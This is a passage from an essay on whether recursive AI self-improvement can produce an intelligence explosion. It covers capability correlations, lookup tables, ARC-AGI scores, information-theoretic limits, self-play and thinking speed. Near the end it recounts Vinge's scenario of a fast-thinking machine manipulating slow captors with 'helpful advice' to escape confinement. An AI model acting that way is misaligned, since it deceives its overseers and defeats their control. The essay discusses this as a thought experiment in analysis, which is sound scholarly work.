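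Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. If progress in algorithms accelerates, progress in broad capabilities accelerates too, unless the benefit to them from each further improvement shrinks fast enough to cancel the acceleration. They expect rapid gains to come first in software, games, mathematics and other work where a computer can easily check the answers, while messier fields lag behind.

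The strong correlations between benchmarks that Krakauer found also appear in newer data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, compared 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on a work benchmark. Using several factors instead of one raised this to 81%. But in one of Krakauer's comparisons, scores in programming and in hard general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, although some of his correlations rest on as few as five models. The strong correlations may also exist only because companies train their models in everything at once.

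An experiment can test this by training a model in one ability alone. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, took a small language model and trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended requests, with rewards from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. These are the scores, in percent:

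| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended requests | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training in mathematics made the model much better at programming, which it had hardly practised. It also improved conversation, but the score was less than half of what direct training achieved. More checkable questions didn't seem to help, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many also scored about 30 in conversation. If H levels off like this no matter how high G goes, loose tracking fails. But this was a small model, and skill at AI research may carry over to other abilities better than skill at mathematics problems does.

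Chalmers also offers a weaker version of premise 2, in which G has to track only the ability to build systems that have H, not H itself. A brilliant designer may be miserable and still know how to create happy beings. An AI that does research but is bad at conversation could use the method of Yin and colleagues to train another model to be good at it. But their method depended on a large collection of human preferences, so the AI would need people to supply the judgements.

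Researchers have begun to test what AI systems can build. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents trained basic language models without human help. The best agent raised the score for calling software functions from 1.5% to 76%, and another raised the score in school mathematics from 20% to nearly 56%. Scores in competition mathematics and writing rose only slightly, to 5% and 10%. On a set of hard science questions, almost all the models did worse than random guessing.

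The more recent *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) covers five fields. On average, the agents improved models by 4.3 points in medicine and 3.2 in programming but made them worse at mathematics. In 24 of 45 cases, the score fell after its best round. Answers in mathematics are among the easiest to check, so easy checking is not enough to ensure improvement. However, these agents were training models with only a few billion parameters, and a company's best system might do much better with the company's full resources.

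Outside these tests, the pattern is also mixed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of evaluations by workers, describes broad AI progress across text-based tasks. Physical work is far behind, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Skill at AI research might therefore lead to an explosion in AI's ability to do office work long before a similar one in housework.

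The gap could also close suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmarks might discover algorithms that let models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Progress in AI research could then spread quickly to fields where practice is scarce and answers are hard to check.

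## Whether knowing more is being more intelligent

A machine can do better than its predecessor just because someone has stored more answers in it. A tourist with a phrase book has facts about a language, a fluent speaker has a skill, and a person who picks up languages quickly has an ability to acquire skills. These usually go together in people, because fast learners end up with more skills and more facts, but a machine can have one without the others.

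### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme case in which programmers list every possible hour-long conversation where one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a remark, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine never works anything out, but it converses as well as an intelligent person. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends on the process that produces it.

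A few stored phrases are enough to fool people briefly. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the number of stored replies rises extremely fast with the length of the conversation. Suppose that the judge uses only 1,000 different words and that every remark is 20 words long. That allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different opening remarks, and the machine needs a reply to each. After every reply, the judge has the same number of options again:

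| Remarks by the judge | Replies needed if any word can follow any other | Replies needed if only 100 words make sense at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 2 | 10¹²⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |
| 3 | 10¹⁸⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |

The middle column is the relevant one because Block requires a sensible reply to whatever the judge says, including nonsense. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write down the list for even three remarks, let alone for the hour that Block's judge talks. Any real machine that converses this well therefore has to work out most of its replies.

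The example still matters for definitions. Universal intelligence and intelligence as Chalmers uses the word both depend only on behaviour, so both would count the list as intelligent. Block says that by "intelligent" he means something like having thought or reason, which Chalmers deliberately sets aside, and not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine has no intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner workings. If so, even a purely behavioural definition could exclude it.

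For an intelligence explosion, the main problem with the list is that its contents come from the programmers. If they don't know how to build a more intelligent machine, the list won't contain instructions for building one, except by luck.

### Lists and rules

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a number that separates such a list from a system that works things out:

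intelligence density = log₂(N) / C

N is the number of independent answers the system can give, meaning answers that don't help to predict one another. C is the length, in bits, of a full description of the system. A system memorises if C has to grow with the number of answers. It knows a domain if a fixed mechanism can keep giving correct answers without limit.

Multiplication is Choi's main example. One can store the answer to every problem, or store only the one-digit times table together with the rules for carrying, which takes about 800 bits. If each pair of numbers counts as a separate problem, the densities are roughly:

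| Longest numbers allowed | Entries in a full list | Density of the list | Density of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 digits | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.083 |
| 100 digits | 10²⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

For one-digit numbers, the list is slightly better. As the numbers get longer, the list's density falls towards zero, while the density of the rules rises without limit. Choi groups Block's machine with the lists, and human brains and language models with the systems that know.

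This measure is useful for telling memorising from knowing, but not for ranking systems that know. An 800-bit multiplication program has a far higher density in arithmetic than a brain, which Choi puts at about 10¹⁴ bits. Choi regards the brain's low density as a trade-off for its breadth. A successor could also raise its density just by doing the same things with a shorter program. And the formula counts different answers whether or not they are correct, so a program that multiplied wrongly but consistently could score just as well. Choi treats correctness as a separate matter that depends on the domain.

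### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists draw a related distinction, introduced by Raymond Cattell in the 1940s, between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a strange sequence. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, which a vocabulary test measures. On average, people get worse at unfamiliar puzzles from early adulthood, while their vocabulary keeps growing into late middle age. A lawyer of 60 may therefore be slower at such puzzles than she was at 25 but much better at practising law.

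IQ tests often include vocabulary, which is a kind of knowledge but can still indicate intelligence. People who grow up in the same country hear many of the same words, and those who learn more easily remember more of them. A large vocabulary doesn't show the same thing about a machine trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than GPT-4 on knowledge but much higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason on the spot.

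### Chollet's tests of learning

Gurevich quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. With enough training data, developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 supporting software they had written by hand for a computer game they knew. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People supplied the strategy for the first game, much as they supplied the replies in Block's list.

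Ordinary games are not much better as tests of learning. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt discussed a Claude model that got stuck in one city for three days while playing Pokémon. He pointed out that the model's training data included material about Pokémon, so its progress mixed learning with recall. Kamradt leads ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop started to run tests that avoid this problem.

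The ARC tests are meant to hold prior knowledge fixed by relying only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire soon after birth. It covers objects, beings that pursue goals, simple geometry and small numbers. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

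The puzzles are easy for people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. They used to be very hard for machines, but ARC Prize's *Results* now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because its score depends on how much experience a player needs. For each level, one divides the number of moves a good first-time human player made by the number the AI made, and squares the result. An AI that needs ten times as many moves gets 1%, and one that needs fewer than the human gets no bonus. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. The scores of OpenAI's models since then were:

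| Model | Keeping only its own notes | Also keeping its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So on this test, machines now learn new games from less experience than people do.

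Thorstad suggested ARC as one possible way to quantify intelligence. If we measured intelligence by ARC-AGI-3 scores, the intelligence of the best machine would have risen about 270-fold between March and September 2026. But because the score squares the ratio of moves, a hundredfold rise can mean that a machine needs a tenth as many moves as before. The scale also stops at 100%, so the score has no room for another such rise.

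#### How far ARC controls for knowledge

ARC limits the knowledge needed to solve a puzzle, but a model may still have practised on a huge number of similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* discusses this problem as "knowledge-dependent overfitting". The program that won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Outsiders don't know how much the leading models practised on such puzzles, and measuring intelligence by Chollet's definition requires that figure as well as the score.

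Some systems with very little knowledge can solve a few of the puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, which had no training before it saw a puzzle and got about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a small model trained from scratch got nearly 36%, while the winner of that year's competition got 91%. So a system can learn without a large store of knowledge, but the systems that do best have a lot of it.

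The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more basic doubt when Gurevich asked him about Chollet's definition. He asked what real phenomenon it corresponds to, given that the everyday idea of intelligence is so broad and seems inseparable from what IQ tests measure. The question seems fair, since most people would hesitate to call someone brilliant who could learn anything quickly but had never done so.

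### Knowledge as part of thinking

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could put most of the pieces back in place and a beginner only a few, but when the pieces were arranged at random, the master had no advantage. The master knew thousands of patterns and could therefore remember a group of six pieces as one thing, but did not have a better memory in general.

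Choi makes a similar point about arithmetic. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so someone who had to work out 3 × 4 by repeated addition would lose track of a longer calculation. Memorizing the times table increases C without adding any new answers, so it lowers a person's intelligence density. But it also makes them much faster, and people tend to see fast answers as a sign of intelligence.

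Concepts help more than individual facts do. Anyone who has learned to use Arabic numerals can multiply 47 by 36 on paper, while a much cleverer person who knew only Roman numerals would struggle with XLVII × XXXVI. Jebari and Lundborg could count numerals as techne, a tool that leaves the person's intelligence unchanged. That view is less convincing for concepts that people use in their heads, such as "average" or "natural selection", because it is hard to say how much of a scientist's intelligence would remain without them.

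Machines also make concepts for themselves. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra developed a compact notation for each game that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then one to handle fights with guards, then one to predict where patrols would go. The model did not change during the game, but by the end it could plan moves that it couldn't have planned at the start. The gap between the two columns of scores above probably has a similar cause, since the models did much better when they didn't have to work out the same things again.

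Knowledge can also cause mistakes that a system without it couldn't make. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, two earlier models repeatedly misidentified new games as Tetris, Frogger and other games from their training data. GPT-5.5 labelled one game as possibly Breakout, which has a paddle and a ball, when the game was about combinations of keys.

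In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists "content" as a source of gains in machine capability, alongside better algorithms and faster hardware. Content includes stored facts and libraries of skills, though he admits that the line between content and basic design is blurry. He expected that once a machine could read with good understanding, it could quickly absorb much of what people have written. He describes this as expanding what a system knows rather than making it cleverer. The gain from reading is also largely a one-off, and today's language models have already had most of it, because they learned to read from that same text.

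### If each machine only knows more

Suppose developers stop improving how their machines learn and reason, and each new machine differs from the last only in knowing everything the last one found out. Facts about rivers or kings wouldn't help it design a successor, but findings about AI would. Once a machine knows everything that people and machines have already discovered, though, the next gain has to come from a new discovery. The question is then whether knowing more makes discoveries come faster.

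Knowledge can help produce more knowledge, because some findings are methods for finding other things. But people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond where the remaining fish are always harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, and in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Stricter rules explain part of the decline, but it happened even though researchers had come to know vastly more about biology. Knowledge in general therefore doesn't amplify itself in the way that Chalmers's G has to, though knowledge about how to build AI might for a while.

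AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, shows how far a machine can get in this way. Its method of learning stayed the same throughout its three days of training, and only the numbers stored in its neural network changed. The program searched through possible continuations to find good moves, and the network learned to suggest those moves without searching. The next search started from these suggestions and found even better moves. One could say that the program merely stored the results of its own searches and that, on Chollet's definition, it became enormously more skilled but no more intelligent.

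This worked because the rules of Go clearly determine the result of every game. An AI researcher that stored its own conclusions without testing them would pass on both its discoveries and its mistakes to its successors.

Whether knowing more is enough to make a system more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. General knowledge accounts for 10 of the 100 percentage points in the profile used by Hendrycks and colleagues, so knowing more can raise the score only up to that limit. Universal intelligence increases whenever the added knowledge brings more reward, even if that knowledge consists of ready-made answers. Chollet's definition compares systems that start with similar knowledge, so knowing more is not enough, and on Choi's definition extra stored answers make a system worse.

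Of these definitions, only the profile requires a large store of facts, because it scores that knowledge directly. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, starts with no facts about its surroundings. But it has a built-in preference for simple explanations, and CompressARC also relies on assumptions that its designer built in. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner without any such assumptions would do no better than chance, so every definition based on success at new problems requires some knowledge, if only in the form of built-in assumptions.

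## How much a system can learn without new data

AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, without outside data. Some critics argue that this cannot work in general, because a system cut off from the world can only rearrange the information it already has. If they are right, an isolated machine could rewrite itself many times without gaining any information.

### Why a closed system cannot gain information

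The critics rely on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Someone secretly picks a number from 1 to 8, which takes three bits to specify, and tells you only whether it is odd or even. You now have one bit of information about the number. No amount of thinking about the hint will give you a second bit, because four numbers still fit it equally well. In general, if W is what you want to know, X is your data and Y is anything you compute from X alone, then:

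I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one thing contains about another. If W is the world, X is a machine's data and Y is the successor the machine designs, the successor cannot contain more information about the world than the data does.

In 2008, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a related result about a program that writes a better version of itself, which writes a better version again, and so on. He measured how much information each version contains by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and found that this grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of versions. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) discusses the result.

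Anyone who has the first version can recreate the millionth by running the process and stopping at the right point. A full description of the millionth version therefore needs only the first version, a short instruction to repeat, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write down. The billionth version needs about 30 bits for its number, which is less than four letters of ordinary text take up.

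Even this small increase need not be an improvement. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes Peter de Blanc, who imagined a machine that builds an exact copy of itself except that the copy's model number is one higher. The copies slowly become more complex, because there are too few short descriptions for infinitely many different machines, but model 1,000,000 can't do anything that model 1 couldn't.

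Mahoney's result applies only to an isolated system. In an email quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he says that real self-improvement must not use "external information not available at the start". He therefore excludes human education, evolution and economic development. This condition is much stricter than any Good or Chalmers set, since neither said that the machines would have no access to the world.

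### More complexity is not more ability

Both results are correct, but they rule out self-improvement only if a more capable program has to be more complex. The online discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* has a good counterexample. One program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measured positions and joining them with straight lines. Another stores only the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola from them. The second program is simpler and more accurate.

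Complexity can also increase without any benefit. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that a machine could become more complex just by storing random digits. It also suggests that the history of the universe may have a complexity of only about 500 bits, if the laws of physics can be written in that many. With unlimited time and memory, a program containing those laws could simulate every scientist who ever lived, and the simulation would still have a complexity of about 500 bits. Complexity therefore isn't a measure of what people mean by intelligence, since it gives the same value to the laws of physics alone and to everything civilisation has discovered.

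Yampolskiy also describes a more direct argument, that an agent able to build a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it builds. This is true in the sense that the first agent, by building the second, does whatever the second does, but it leaves out how long this takes. A participant in the *contra anton* discussion notes that AlphaZero after one practice game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ practice games have almost the same complexity, since their descriptions differ only in the number of games. The version with more practice is still more useful to someone who needs a strong opponent soon.

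Mahoney came close to accepting this. He wrote in the same email that, under his definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program that would do better given more time to run.

### Learning Go and chess from the rules

The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. By the standards of the data processing inequality, anyone who knows the rules has nothing left to learn, even though no computer could finish the calculation, because Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions.

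In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training, then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on records of games by human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but within a day the self-taught program, which used no human games, was better at playing Go.

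A larger version, trained for 40 days, got much of its strength from computation during play. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it spent five seconds per move searching through possible continuations, but the same network had a rating of 3,055 without search. The gap corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the player with search, though both had the same data. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

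AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. At Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The short training times understate the computation involved, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating practice games in parallel.

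### Information that a limited machine can use

AlphaZero seems to have learned a great deal, although information theory implies that it learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this conflict arises because classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

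The definition starts from data compression. Anyone who has a program that predicts the data can store the data in two parts: the program itself, and the details that the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, one chooses the program P that makes the total as short as possible:

total length = |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability that it gives to the data X. The length of the best program is the epiplexity. The other term, which Finzi and colleagues call time-bounded entropy, is the part that still looks random. Some made-up figures for three files of a million bits each show the difference:

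| File | Epiplexity | Part that looks random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 in alternation | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| A novel | 50,000 bits | 250,000 bits |
| Results of coin tosses | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The coin tosses contain the most information in the classical sense, but there is almost nothing to learn from them. How much a reader can learn also depends on the time limit. An encrypted novel looks like coin tosses to a reader without the key, but with unlimited time the reader could try every key.

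Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. At each step of training, they measure how far the network's loss is above its final level, then add up these differences. The total is large when the loss falls slowly over a long time. It is small for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss falls at once. This quick method typically gives figures several times larger than a more rigorous one, but the ranking of datasets by how much structure they have is usually the same with both.

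In one experiment, they used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Writing down such a rule takes only eight bits. They trained language models to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps:

| Rule | Result of applying it | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | A simple repeating pattern | Everything, almost at once |
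| Rule 30 | Apparent randomness | Almost nothing |
| Rule 54 | A mixture of structure and randomness | A lot, slowly |

All three rules are equally short, and the computer did the same amount of work to apply each one. So a closed system can produce a lot of learnable structure from a very short description, but it can also produce pure noise.

With Rule 54, models that had little computing power learned shortcuts, such as recognising shapes that move along the row and predicting what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a different method worked better, probably applying the rule step by step, and the epiplexity suddenly fell. Similarly, a Go player with unlimited computing power would need only the rules, but AlphaZero can't search every possible game, so it needs a network with tens of millions of parameters.

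Both sides are therefore right about AlphaZero. Its training added nothing to what the rules of the game already imply, but it let AlphaZero use those implications within seconds. An intelligence explosion would need only this kind of improvement in speed, because real machines always have limited time.

Rearranging data can make a difference, although the critics say it achieves nothing. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves followed by the final position, or the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information, but guessing the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that had to do this learned more structure. After further training, they were about as good as the other models at chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. However, epiplexity measures only how much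 structure a model learns, and that structure may be useless for a particular task.

### What thinking cannot supply

AlphaZero could not learn from self-play which opening is most popular at a particular chess club. Most of what people want to know also does not follow from any rules that a machine already has.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this point against Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion. He takes prediction to be an essential part of intelligence and describes it with Bayes's rule. A system starts with a "prior", the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data, and then updates these probabilities. It can improve in four ways:

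- It can calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It could have a better prior, but it can't find one by thinking, because the prior is by definition whatever it believes before it has data.
- It can get better data, which has no fixed limit but requires contact with the world.

Benthall concludes that improving algorithms alone would not cause an explosion. He adds that if improvement gets harder in proportion to intelligence, Bostrom's equation gives steady rather than exponential growth.

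Benthall is right that the first two kinds of improvement must end somewhere, but this doesn't tell us how far away the end is. AlphaZero improved enormously just by making better use of what followed from the rules. The *contra anton* discussion mentions other untapped sources, such as unproved theorems that follow from known axioms and the roughly 100,000 years of video on YouTube. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. It is much stronger in fields where people already use the available data well.

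#### The square root of the number of observations

A simple estimate shows what happens when the data run out. A new drug lowers blood pressure by some unknown average amount, and individual responses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers test *n* people and take the average, their typical error is 10/√*n*:

| People tested | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
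| 100 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

To make the error in an estimate ten times smaller, a researcher has to test a hundred times as many people. A better method of analysis helps a little. If the responses follow a bell curve, a researcher who uses the median (the middle value) needs about 57% more people than one who uses the average to get the same accuracy. In that case, no method can do better than the average without additional information.

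A more intelligent researcher might have information that helps predict how people will respond. If age and weight explained half the variance in people's responses, adjusting for them would make 100 people as informative as 200. But making 100 people as informative as a million would require predicting almost everyone's response in advance, which would take a lot of earlier data about how the body works.

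Language models learn from text even more slowly than a square-root law would imply. In the formula Finzi and colleagues use, ten times as much text removes only about half of the loss due to limited data, whereas a square-root law would remove two thirds. They also calculate that as computing power increases, the structure a model can extract from a fixed amount of text approaches a ceiling. With ten times as much text, the ceiling is about five times as high. These figures come from models trained in 2022 or earlier. A better learning method could change them, but it could not extract information that the text doesn't contain.

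#### Hurricanes and chaos

Weather forecasting shows how much a better method can extract from data. Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Models of this type learn from records of past weather and don't depend on a new kind of satellite. So the data probably already contained enough information to forecast at least a day further ahead with the same accuracy, and the earlier models didn't use it.

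Each extra day of accurate forecast is harder to gain because the atmosphere is chaotic. The standard small example of chaos is the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a very simplified flow of air. A "Lyapunov time" is the time it takes a tiny error in the starting point to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the starting point is measured to one part in a thousand, the error is as large as the system after about seven Lyapunov times. A measurement ten times as accurate delays this by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

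Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict this system 30 Lyapunov times ahead. Knowing the starting point to about one part in a thousand made almost no difference to its predictions. But the model did learn which states are common and which are rare, much as someone can know a city's climate without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next year. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements could do no better at that range. It could ask for better measurements, but those would be new data.

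### Language models that learn from their own output

A language model can write its own training material, so in principle it can learn from itself as AlphaZero did. The results depend largely on whether anything checks what it writes.

If each generation of a language model learns only from text written by the previous one, it can lose information about the original human text but can't recover it, as the data processing inequality implies. For example, a word that makes up one in 10,000 words has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000 words. A model that learned only from that sample wouldn't know the word, and neither would its successors. Researchers call this decline "model collapse". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which even a very small share of model-generated text could stop larger training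 sets from improving a model. It also reports that models which revise their own answers without outside feedback usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse.

Reliable checks are easiest to get in programming. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles, such as predicting what a piece of code would output. Ordinary software ran the code to check the model's answers, and the model trained on the results. A model with seven billion parameters gained about 10 percentage points on average across tests of programming and mathematics, without any further human examples. The software contained no information about the outside world, but it reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as the rules of Go do.

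Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar check without retraining the model. According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, it writes variations of programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best-known older method. It also sped up a piece of software used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. Measuring the software's speed requires running it on a real chip, so this loop did get new data, but the data were easy to collect and arrived quickly.

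*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a weaker check. One copy of a model made up mathematics questions, and another answered each of them several times. The system treated the most common answer as correct and trained the second copy on it. After three rounds, a model with four billion parameters had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. Over the same rounds, the share of training answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, because the questions were getting harder.

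All these models had already read a huge amount of human text before they began to train themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether self-training produces new methods of reasoning or only brings out abilities that a model already had. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, it is a way to finish learning from the human text, and the gains will stop once all those abilities have been brought out. AlphaZero trained without any human games, so its gains can't have come from them.

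## Whether thinking faster, or in many copies, is thinking better

A machine that gets no new data can still do more with what it has, by thinking faster or by sharing the work among copies. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not make a machine more intelligent. That is clear enough when the machine only does the same things sooner, but less clear when it uses the saved time to think further.

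### Why Chalmers leaves speed out

The stipulation lets Chalmers separate Good's argument from Solomonoff's argument for a speed explosion. In Chalmers's own argument, speed affects only the timing. Faster hardware would shorten each generation, which helps to explain why AI++ might follow soon after AI+, but not why the series should reach AI++ at all.

He has to stipulate this explicitly because he also measures intelligence by behaviour, and a machine that answers in a second behaves differently from one that takes an hour. The two assumptions are easy to reconcile for a calculator, which gives the same answers at any speed. They are harder to reconcile for AlphaGo Zero, because with five seconds per move on a faster computer, the same program would have searched more continuations and probably played better.

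Hutter notes that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which give better answers the longer they run. If such a program has a deadline, a faster computer improves its answers. On simple, well-defined problems, some of these programs eventually find the best possible answer, but on complicated ones that involve learning, they usually stop improving before they reach it. Extra speed can therefore bring a machine closer to the best its program could do with unlimited time, but no further. The value of that speed depends on how good the program's answers could eventually become.

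### A dog's mind at great speed

The best-known argument that speed is not enough comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In discussing whether people could keep a dangerous machine locked up, Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

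Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than a faster human mind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He said the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) objects to the intelligence explosion on the grounds that thinking faster does not necessarily make something more intelligent. Computers keep getting faster, but a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Walsh also doubts that a higher clock speed could replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence depends on. In an excerpt from his later book *2062*, published by Scroll.in, he adds that the faster dog would still dream of squirrels and sticks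 and would still lack complex language.

One of Yampolskiy's replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* is that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so greater speed would raise a person's IQ. This is true up to a point. Suppose a woman answers 40 of a test's 60 questions before time runs out, and could answer 50 with unlimited time. She might score 50 at twice her normal speed, but she would score no higher at a million times her normal speed, and a dog would score zero at any speed.

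He also points out that nobody has tested a faster dog. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and he thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess if it were trained for thousands of years. He compares the dog to Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that could recognise live speech if it were faster. But a faster 286 would still need someone to give it a speech-recognition program, and a dog may have no equivalent program for chess.

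#### Twenty poodles

*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a message to a mailing list, describes how someone could supply the program. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and paw pushes as output. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer and run them very fast. The dogs follow written instructions that simulate the brain of a human genius. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the output at each step is whatever most of the dogs chose.

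In principle, the dogs could simulate the genius, but they would have to work extremely fast. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. If the dogs performed one operation per second, they would need at least 32 million years to simulate one second of the genius's thought. A millionfold speed-up would reduce this to 32 years.

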